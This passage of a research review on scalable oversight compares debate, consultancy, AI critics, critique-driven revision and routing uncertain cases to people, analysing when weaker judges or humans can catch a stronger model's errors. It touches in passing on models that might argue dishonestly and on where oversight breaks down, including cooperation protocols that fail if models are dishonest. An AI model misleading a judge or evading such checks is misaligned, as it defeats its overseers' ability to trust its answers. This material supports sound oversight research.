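| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 78.3 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 89.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 83.1 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 78.1 |

Debate beat accepting everything in all five pairs, by 12 to 29 points, but that gain didn't always come from the arguments. The gpt-oss judge got all of its improvement from reading the solution, and none from the critic. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, barely beat accepting everything until it read some arguments.

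The last column shows that in every pair, the critic's own verdict was within 4 points of the judge's verdict after the debate, so a developer could have skipped the judge and asked the critic. The judge is useful only if the developer trusts it more than the critic. These experiments don't test whether that trust would be justified, because nobody gave the critic a reason to mislead.

The critics also missed many errors, agreeing with about half of the proposer's wrong solutions in both the Claude pair and the gpt-oss pair. The critic and proposer in each pair are the same model, so they probably share many blind spots.

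### Changing the judge instead of the debaters

No two of these pairs share a judge, so the study can't show what happens when only the debaters improve. Elasky and colleagues did test the effect of improving only the judge, by giving the transcripts from the Qwen3.5-122B debaters to a judge of the same size, with two different prompts. The figures are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
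|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The debate score barely moved. The gain shrank because the stronger judge needed less help.

The prompt made a surprisingly large difference to the smaller judge. Elasky and colleagues think the original prompt made it reject correct programs, because it included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and do its own checks. But in consultancy with that prompt, the judge wrongly rejected only 3.5% of all programs and wrongly accepted 16%. The prompt also included instructions to demand a specific failing input before rejecting a program and to lean towards acceptance when in doubt, which seem a likelier cause of its errors. Either way, half of the 14-point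 gain came from the original prompt lowering the baseline, so 7.3 points is the better estimate. A simpler prompt doesn't always help, since it made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format.

Khan and colleagues had found that when the judge couldn't read the story, debate's advantage over the other protocols grew as the judge got stronger. The two results are compatible, because a more capable judge is better at using a debate but may also be better at managing without one. The first effect matters more when the judge can't read the story, which limits how well it can do alone, but the second can matter more when the judge sees the whole problem.

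In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models as judges while keeping the debaters the same. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about 10 little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The five experiments involved 507 people.

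| Judge | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People gained 16 points from debate and nothing from consultancy. Results for models varied, and in most settings debate gave them no comparable gain. The GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 rows show judges that the researchers hadn't prompted to hold a particular belief. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be chance (p = 0.068).

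The contrast in the title is weaker than it sounds, because the models had much less room to improve than people did. Debate removed 28% of people's errors and 37% of GPT-5.2's. People also started below 50% accuracy, and after the debate they were still only about 8 points above chance. But having less room to improve can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 got worse.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. When people used weighted voting, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No panel of models improved significantly. When the models on a panel were all alike and discussed the question, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to change its answer than a lone judge with the wrong one, even when the judge with the right answer had been more confident.

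In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the judge's job easier. They start with two strong models that disagree about an expert-level question, one of which is right. Each model looks for the crux, the specific claim or step that the disagreement depends on, and may then switch to the other's answer instead of defending its own to the end. If the models agree, the judge only has to confirm the result. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with debate.

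A simplified version of their model shows when this should work. Let q be the judge's chance of choosing the right answer when the two models disagree. In a debate, they always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is q. If the models cooperate and the judge accepts whatever they agree on, then

$$\text{accuracy} = A_{\text{right}} + q\,(1 - A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}})$$

where the two A terms are the shares of disputes that end in agreement on the right and the wrong answer. Cooperation beats debate if

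$$\frac{A_{\text{right}}}{A_{\text{right}}+A_{\text{wrong}}} > q$$

This means that cooperation beats debate only when the models' agreements are right more often than the judge would be. Suppose the models agree on 60% of disputes, 70% of those agreements are right, and the judge decides the rest. If the judge can only guess, cooperation gets 62% of disputes right and debate gets 50%. If the judge picks correctly 80% of the time, cooperation gets 74% right and debate gets 80%. Letting the models settle disputes themselves therefore risks less accuracy when the judge is weaker.

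Debate scored 49.2% on average, about what a judge would get by guessing between the two answers, so cooperation beat a form of debate that had not helped the judge. Cooperation also gives up much of the oversight, because a judge that nearly always accepts an agreement is close to OpenTrust, the hypothetical protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI chooses. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly, and concede that both protocols are vulnerable if they don't.

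### Policy strength, capability gap or critic's margin?

A debater's strength alone is a poor predictor of how much debate helps a weak judge. Stronger debaters helped judges more when the debaters could quote from a hidden text, but made no clear difference when they couldn't. In the five newer pairs, the gains didn't consistently rise with the debater's solve rate.

The capability gap between debaters and judge predicts somewhat better whether debate will help. A judge that can do the task as well as the debaters has little to learn from them, as the gains of 3.3 and 1.9 points show. Jiang and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that a protocol can't be guaranteed to help the judge unless at least one of the models advising it is more capable than the judge. But a gap isn't enough, since the smallest Qwen judge and Gemma 7B were both well behind their debaters and gained nothing.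 Oversight can also succeed less often as the gap widens, as it did in the debate game that Engels and colleagues studied.

The critic's margin over the judge is the best predictor so far of how much debate helps, although the evidence is from one study. It is more specific than the capability gap because it measures the skill the judge needs from the critic, which is telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer can also measure it on a small labelled sample before running any debates. But the margin only indicates how much the judge could gain. A judge that repeats the critic's claims without checking them will also repeat the critic's mistakes.

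If the debaters improve while the judge stays the same, this margin could grow or shrink. A stronger critic should be better at finding errors, but a stronger proposer makes errors that are harder to find, and the two are usually the same model. Nobody has yet measured the margin across a series of increasingly strong debaters with one fixed judge. That experiment would settle whether debate avoids the decline seen with ordinary verifiers.

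## Do written critiques help less as answers improve?

In the debate experiments of Elasky and colleagues, a single written critique provided nearly all the benefit of a full debate. A critique helps a judge if it points out a real flaw the judge would have missed. Using a critique to revise an answer is harder, because the policy has to fix real flaws without ruining answers that were already right.

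### Helping people find flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test by OpenAI of whether critiques help human judges. OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to critique such summaries. It then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. People who saw eight critiques by the best model found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

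Some of these could have been false alarms that people accepted too easily. To check, the researchers included summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged about the same share of objections to be valid whether people had help (71%) or not (73%). The largest increases were in reports of minor flaws and of things the summary had left out.

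Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing capability. Fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries had no flaws that people could find, compared with over 30% of the strongest models'. Flawed summaries from stronger models were also harder to critique. Stronger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than weaker models did, both among flawed summaries and among all summaries, so critiques became more useful overall even though there were fewer flaws to find.

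It is unclear how far this trend extends. Even the best of these models wrote flawed summaries most of the time, so critiques had plenty of flaws to point out. People also judged which summaries were flawed, so a summary whose flaws were too subtle for them to notice would have counted as good. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks that a program could grade, such as adding six-digit numbers.

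### Knowing about a flaw without explaining it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor but not say why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing three ways to get a summary from the same model:

- **Generating**: take the first summary the model writes.
- **Discriminating**: take two summaries and keep the one that the model thinks is less likely to be flawed.
- **Critiquing**: take two summaries, have the model critique both, and keep the one with the less serious flaw, according to a person who reads the critiques.

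If discriminating gives better summaries than generating, the model can recognise some of its own poor work. If discriminating also gives better summaries than critiquing, the model is detecting problems that its critiques leave out, and a person who relies on the critiques will miss those problems.

Models were better at discriminating and critiquing than at generating, except when they couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, discriminating also beat critiquing by about the same margin at every model size, so although larger models explained more flaws, they still seemed to detect some that they didn't explain. Discriminating also beat critiquing on logic puzzles, but critiquing did better on addition and reading comprehension. The test slightly favored critiquing because a person discarded invalid critiques, so wrong guesses did little to lower a model's score.

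The lead of both methods over generating may have grown slightly with model size. Larger models could have gained more from choosing between two summaries because they had more room to improve, even if they were no better at telling the summaries apart. If a share p of summaries is flawless, choosing between two can raise that share by at most p(1 − p), which is about 13 points when p is 15% and 21 points when it is 30%.

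### A person with a critic, or the critic alone?

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) examined a harder task, reviewing programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write reviews that people would rate highly. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the humans had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred a model's review to a human's in 63% of cases.

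Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but they reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. This is probably because each reviewer started from the model's list of comments and deleted comments more often than they added new ones. Deleting comments removes false alarms but can't uncover a bug the model missed. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* also reports that people preferred the joint reviews to those of an unassisted person more than 60% of the time. That comparison shows that CriticGPT helped the reviewers, but it doesn't show whether the joint reviews were better than CriticGPT's own.

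Removing false alarms becomes more valuable as programs get better. Suppose a critic reports a serious bug in 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If half of all programs are faulty, 80% of its reports are correct. If only 5% are faulty, 17% are correct, and a reviewer must dismiss nearly five false reports for every real one. Every program in the CriticGPT tests contained a known bug, so the results don't show how often CriticGPT would report a serious bug in a sound program.

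Developers can partly adjust for this. McAleese and colleagues varied the length of CriticGPT's reviews and found that longer ones caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. Shorter reviews would therefore suit a policy that makes few mistakes, though they would miss more of those mistakes.

### Can a weak critic recognise errors it would make itself?

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that critics can be much weaker than the models they check. In its procedure, one model writes a mathematics question, the others answer it, and the first model looks for errors in their answers. Other models then rule on each alleged error, and people decide the cases where those models disagree.

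In a follow-up analysis, the researchers used GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight they were testing, as a proxy for ground truth. GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of its verdicts as a critic. Across all eight models, answer accuracy ranged from 16% to 99%, while GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of their verdicts as critics. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

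High agreement can also come from a sample in which nearly every case has the same verdict. We can check this using the F1 scores that they report alongside agreement. Suppose a critic and GPT-5.4 agree on a share a of cases, and all of those agreements are of the kind that F1 treats as positive, such as "this answer contains an error". Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

If some of the agreements were of the opposite kind, F1 would be lower.

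| Model | Answers correct | Critique agreement | Reported F1 | F1 if all agreements are of one kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 98.9% | 93.9% | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.7% | 94.6% | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 91.9% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 88.3% | 0.938 | 0.938 |
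| Phi-4 | 31.5% | 92.4% | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 95.3% | 0.976 | 0.976 |

The last two columns match almost exactly, so nearly all the agreements must be of one kind, either acceptances or objections. But critics in the main experiment accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618, so a sample of all these verdicts should contain many agreements of both kinds. The most likely explanation is that the follow-up counted only objections. If so, the 95% agreement means that GPT-3.5 was usually right when it objected. It doesn't measure how many errors GPT-3.5 missed, since a critic that objected only to one glaring mistake would score 100%.

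Objecting correctly still takes some skill. About 65% of the answers were correct on average, so a critic that objected at random would have been right only about 35% of the time. But the errors were probably easy to find, because the four weakest models produced about 96% of all the wrong answers, assuming every model answered equally many questions. The study is therefore good evidence that weak critics can recognise weak models' errors, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can recognise a strong model's.

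The rulings on alleged errors have the same problem. When the judge models agreed unanimously, they upheld 566 allegations and rejected 10, so a judge that upheld everything would have matched 98% of those rulings. This makes it less impressive that weak models could replace the human judges without changing the rankings much.

Some errors went undetected. Marro and colleagues took answers that nobody had proved wrong and compared pairs that addressed the same question. In 4.2% of pairs the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one of them must be wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This could mean that fewer errors go undetected as models improve, but the comparison misses any mistake that two strong models share.

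### When revision does more harm than good

When the policy revises its own answers, the critic can do damage as well as good. Suppose the policy is right on a share p of its first answers. The rescue rate r is the share of wrong answers that become right after criticism, and the damage rate d is the share of right answers that become wrong. Then

$$\text{gain} = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

The gain is positive only if d/r is less than (1 − p)/p. At a baseline of 50%, the critic's damage rate on right answers must be lower than its rescue rate on wrong ones. At 90%, the damage rate must be less than one ninth of the rescue rate, and at 99%, less than one ninety-ninth. The table assumes a rescue rate of 40% and a damage rate of 5%.

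| Baseline accuracy | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5 | 35% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 20% |
| 90% | −0.5 | −5% |
| 95% | −2.75 | −55% |

With fixed rates, the gain falls linearly as p rises and reaches zero at p = r/(r + d), which is 89% here. The share of errors removed also falls, whereas it rises with a filter.

This formula also covers the yes-or-no judge that stopped helping at a baseline of 92%, a special case in which rejecting a wrong answer is enough to repair it. On most other tasks, the policy has to work out a better answer after the critique, so a stronger policy may have a higher rescue rate with the same critic. Whether revision helps a stronger policy less therefore depends on how r and d change as p rises.

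*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures to calculate both rates for criticism that contains no information. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science, then challenged the answer, asked the model to check it, or endorsed it. The feedback never mentioned a specific flaw. The rates below are averages over the three subjects.

| Policy | First answer right | Rescue rate | Damage rate | Gain (points) |
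|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 39.2% | 0.5% | 3.6% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.3% | 5.1% | 5.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-max | 58.4% | 6.5% | 5.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to handle criticism | 46.6% | 15.2% | 3.6% | +6.4 |
| The same, with an extra step to settle the answer | 46.6% | 25.4% | 9.8% | +9.0 |

Without special training, none of the models gained much from being asked to think again. Qwen3-max had a higher rescue rate than damage rate, but it still lost accuracy because it started with more right answers than wrong ones. Its biology percentages are consistent with a test of 172 questions on which it corrected 8 of 84 wrong answers and changed 12 of 88 right answers to wrong ones.

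The training rewarded the model for repairing wrong answers and keeping right ones, and penalised it for spoiling right ones. When the researchers rewarded only correct final answers, repairs and damage both rose and nearly cancelled out. In the last row, an additional model reads the candidate answers and picks one. This raised the rescue rate but nearly tripled the damage rate. At the rates in the table, the extra step would help a policy with a baseline accuracy below about 62% and hurt one above that, so a developer who tested it only on a weak policy could draw the wrong conclusion about a strong one.

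### Two more problems out of sixty

Specific criticism should do better, even from a weaker model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Qwen3-8B solved 71.67% of the problems alone and 75.00% after revising its answers using critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.00% itself.

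This is an increase from 43 problems to 45. Even if the critic fixed two answers and spoiled none, two changes that were each equally likely to help or hurt would both help a quarter of the time. A net gain of two could also come from ten fixed answers and eight spoiled ones, in which case the critic would lower the score if the baseline were slightly higher.

Jin and colleagues tested the effect of critique quality with a different pair of models, on GPQA's science questions and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. For each problem, they reused one critique for all attempts. The "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, if any had, and the "worst" was one that had done the reverse. They did not test the best or worst critiques on AIME. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

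| Critique used | GPQA, one attempt | GPQA, any of 16 | IFEval, one attempt | IFEval, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 77.8 |
| Written for that answer | 52.0 | 90.4 | 72.1 | 90.8 |
| Best | 51.5 | 92.4 | 73.8 | 90.9 |
| Random | 52.0 | 87.4 | 71.3 | 88.5 |
| Worst | 51.5 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 88.0 |

Critique quality clearly mattered on GPQA with 16 attempts, where a random critique gave about half the usual gain and the worst critique gave none. On IFEval, even the worst critique gave more than three quarters of the usual gain. Most of the gain on IFEval may come from having a second try at following the instructions, regardless of the critique's content.

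The 16-attempt scores can also hide damage to individual answers. A problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, so spoiling one right answer doesn't lower the score if another remains. This scoring favours anything that makes answers more varied, since sixteen random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 99% of the time. The single-attempt scores are a better guide to whether a user gets a right answer, and on GPQA they rose by only 1.5 points. On IFEval, all four kinds should have given similar single-attempt results because there is only one critique to choose from, but they differed by up to 5.5 points, which makes those scores hard to interpret.

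There is no control in which the policy revises its answer without a critique. Saunders and colleagues included one in 2022. Their larger models improved their summaries by revising them, while the smaller ones barely improved theirs. Revising with a critique seemed to beat revising without one only if the model first wrote several critiques and chose the best. Writing eight revisions without a critique and choosing the best may have worked even better.

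Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to answer as they would after reading a good critique. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On GPQA, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method requires known correct answers as well as a weak critic, because it keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct.

### Rescues and regressions in coding agents

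*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied critiques of coding agents, models that complete a programming task over many steps. While the agent works, a critic model reads its actions and may send it a note about a problem. In one task, an agent wrote a function that should have recognised built-in mailbox labels, but the function compared each label with the wrong part of a list, so it never found a match. The critic pointed out the mistake and suggested a label to test. The agent corrected the function and completed the task, which it had failed in all three attempts without the critic.

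The critic was usually GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks, its notes raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B by 12.4 points from a baseline of 23.6%, and that of the stronger Qwen3.8-27B by 7.9 points from 65.9%. The stronger Qwen model gained fewer points, but the critic cut its failures by 23%, compared with 16% for the weaker one. If the critic had rescued failures and damaged successes at the same rates for both models, the percentage cut would have been smaller for the stronger one. So the smaller gain here doesn't mean that the critiques became less effective.

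A policy can also be too weak to benefit from a critic's notes. Qwen3.5-9B solved none of the tasks in DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, with or without a critic. On the other two benchmarks, it often changed its code soon after receiving a note, but it fixed only about half of the problems in the two most common categories. Its rescue rate was therefore limited partly by its ability to use the advice.

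Mei and colleagues also counted rescues among tasks a policy had never solved without the critic, and regressions among tasks it had always solved. Stronger policies tended to have more of both. The researchers suggest that stronger models act on feedback more readily, whether or not it is right.

Under the formula, the gain can shrink even when the rescue and damage rates both rise. In a made-up example, a weak policy with a baseline of 30%, a rescue rate of 20% and a damage rate of 2% gains 13.4 points. A strong policy with a baseline of 75%, a rescue rate of 30% and a damage rate of 8% gains only 1.5 points, and it would gain 6 if its damage rate were also 2%. The strong policy makes better use of good advice, but it starts with fewer wrong answers to fix, and the higher damage rate applies to a larger number of right answers.

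Some of the rescues and regressions are probably luck. A policy with a 50% chance of solving a task has a one-in-eight chance of failing three attempts in a row, and the same chance of succeeding in all three. The next attempt will then have the opposite result half the time, even if the critic has no effect. Mei and colleagues also counted only attempts in which the critic sent a note. The critic was more likely to send one when an attempt was going badly, so some of the regressions would have happened anyway.

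Better screening of the notes may prevent some of the damage. Normally, the critic model checks each note against the evidence before the agent sees it, and checks again before treating the problem as solved. Without these checks, the gain for Qwen3.8-27B fell from 7.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench, from 8.9 to 4.5 on DeepSWE, and from 4.0 to 3.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The checks mattered least on SWE-Bench Pro, where the baseline was highest, though the differences are uncertain with three runs per benchmark. If the checks worked only by lowering the damage rate equally on every benchmark, they should have mattered most there. They may also raise the rescue rate by making the critic follow up on problems that the agent hasn't fixed.

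Strong policies could also benefit from criticising themselves. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gained 6.2 points as their own critics. The weaker Qwen3.5-9B gained at most 2.7 points from its own criticism on any benchmark, but at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's criticism on the two benchmarks where Qwen could solve some tasks. A strong policy can evidently find some of its own mistakes when prompted to look. But self-criticism uses extra computation, and the researchers didn't test whether the policies would have gained as much by using it on the task.

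## What can people add once the model outperforms them?

Code reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it caught alone, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. To correct a stronger model's answers, a person has to know something the model doesn't or notice that its reasoning has gone wrong. A better model could make the person's extra knowledge useless without affecting their ability to notice bad reasoning, so it matters which of the two produced the gains in earlier experiments.

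### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant scored about 18 points higher than the assistant alone. The gain was about the same on specialist exam questions and on questions about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to look through.

The participants' notes describe something like cross-examination of the assistant. They asked for definitions and individual facts before asking the question itself. They reset the conversation to see whether the assistant would repeat a claim, and turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. For the stories, they asked for quotations and checked them against the text.

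The results come from four people per task, who saw the right answer after each question. Real overseers would not see it. The participants also became overconfident. When the researchers combined the four participants' votes on the exam questions, weighted by confidence, the group was 99% sure of 84 answers, but 19% of those were wrong.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia and colleagues suggested from the transcripts that people answered the exam questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the assistant. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. The gap was wider in a second dataset from the same researchers, but there was no gap for the story questions.

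This is weak evidence by itself, because people probably talk for longer about harder questions whatever strategy they use. The scores provide another test. If people know some answers for certain and guess among four options on the rest, an unaided score of 57.2% means that they know about 43%. Deferring on the other 57%, to a model that is right 57.2% of the time, would give

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 76\%$$

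The actual score was 75.4%, so the strategy could explain the whole gain on exam questions. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, about 5 points below the actual score. Participants could check quotations for the stories, so they may have done some real evaluation.

The close match on exam questions depends on the model being equally accurate whether or not people know the answer. It was probably more accurate on questions that people could answer. If it got 70% of those right, it must have got only about 48% of the others right, and the strategy would have scored about 70%. About 5 points of the gain would then need another explanation.

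To see what happens to this strategy as models improve, let k be the share of answers that the person knows, and a the model's accuracy on those questions. The person improves on the model only when they know the answer and it doesn't, so

$$\text{gain} = k(1-a)$$

The table shows a person who knows 40% of the answers and can always tell which ones they know.

| Model | Right where the person knows | Right on the rest | Model alone | Person and model | Gain (points) |
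|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 50% | 54% | 70% | 16 |
| Learns only what the person doesn't know | 60% | 90% | 78% | 94% | 16 |
| Learns both | 95% | 90% | 92% | 94% | 2 |
| Learns everything the person knows | 100% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The second model is more accurate than the fourth, yet the person adds 16 points to the second and nothing to the fourth, so baseline accuracy alone doesn't determine the gain. Recchia and colleagues warn in the 2026 version of their paper that the strategy stops providing meaningful oversight as models become more capable. That is likely for exam facts, which models learn in large numbers, but less likely for knowledge that never appears in training data, such as how a particular office works.

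People also have to recognise when they know better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who sometimes misuse an AI's advice. In this model, a sufficiently strong AI is more accurate alone than with the person. If the AI's information overlaps heavily with the person's, a weak AI also makes the person less accurate, so the pair is more accurate than either alone only when the AI's ability lies between two limits. Those limits move closer together as the overlap grows.

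### Checking a model that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues designed their experiments so that prior knowledge would help little. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer alone and then talked to GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5 alone answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

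People got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the model, which was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. The model got one of each participant's questions wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) answered that question correctly. To reach 71% overall, they must have got about 82% of the other questions right. Per hundred questions, then, people corrected about 9 of the model's 25 errors but gave wrong answers to about 13 of the 75 questions it got right.

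Some of those corrections didn't come from careful checking. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model argued for the right answer, although it had chosen the wrong one when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 40 others, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Those 40 account for about a fifth of the questions the model had got wrong.

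Talking to the model also made people more confident in its mistakes. The odds they gave to its answer typically rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. The half of participants who first read the model's arguments for both options were more accurate than the others on the questions the model got wrong. They scored 73% across all questions, against 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit.

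The second study gave people more time and better sources. 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on the same subjects and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would help, so the study did not test good guidance.

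People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. A later group, who earned $15 for each correct answer, showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people may have taken support for any claim in the answer as support for its conclusion.

A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw the answers without the list. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to prove much, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. But these results are what we would expect if seeing the model's answer pulls everyone towards the model's accuracy, including people who could have beaten it.

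### Who is better at the task?

The same difficulty appears in a much larger body of research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were the stronger party, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

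One of the pooled papers shows the contrast with the same interface, similar participants and an equally accurate AI. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 | 55 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 73 | 81 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The experimental setup may also matter, because in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. In that setup, a skilled person can ignore weak advice without losing accuracy, but someone less skilled than the AI loses accuracy by overruling it too often.

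The meta-analysis therefore shows that accuracy tends to fall when the weaker party makes the final decision on every case, but the weaker party may still have something to contribute. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. That comparison is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but it suggests giving people only the cases where they are likely to help.

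### Sending people the uncertain cases

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, did this, and the result was more accurate than a model that itself outperformed the people checking it. The study used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to users. An AI fact-checker, built from Gemini 1.5 Pro and a search engine, judged whether each sentence was accurate. The fact-checker plays the part of the policy here because its verdicts are the answers under oversight.

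The AI fact-checker matched the labels of specially trained human raters 87.7% of the time. People recruited online matched them 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. Replacing all the AI's verdicts with the majority votes would therefore have lowered agreement with the trained raters by about 7 percentage points.

Jain and colleagues used confidence-based routing. They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with the majority verdict. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the people's majority vote. People got 71.3% of the 280 sentences routed to them right, compared with 60.5% for the AI on the same sentences.

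In general, if s is the share of cases sent to people, and h and m are the accuracies of the people and the model on those cases, then

$$\text{gain} = s(h-m) = \frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3-60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

That matches the reported rise from 87.7% to 89.3%, which removed about 13% of the fact-checker's errors. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, so some of the gain may be luck. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

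Routing worked because the AI fact-checker's accuracy fell steeply as its confidence fell, while people's accuracy fell less. The AI's uncertainty showed where it was likely to be wrong, and people judged those sentences independently, so they didn't have to notice its mistakes or even see its answers.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways for the AI to help people with the uncertain sentences. When it showed its reasoning and verdict, people did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong, with no clear benefit overall. Overall accuracy rose significantly only when the AI showed search results and selected quotations without a conclusion. With this help, individual accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. People improved by 8 points where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did no worse where it was wrong.

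In Recchia and colleagues' second study, by contrast, people knew the model's conclusion before they looked for evidence. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that an overseer should see the evidence a model has found before seeing its conclusion. Showing people two opposing AI arguments, as in a short debate, didn't help.

A follow-up collected enough ratings with evidence to take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3% and removed about 29% of the fact-checker's errors. Evidence may not explain all of the rise from 71.3% to 84.5%, because the follow-up was open to people who had practised in the earlier rounds.

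### When routing stops working

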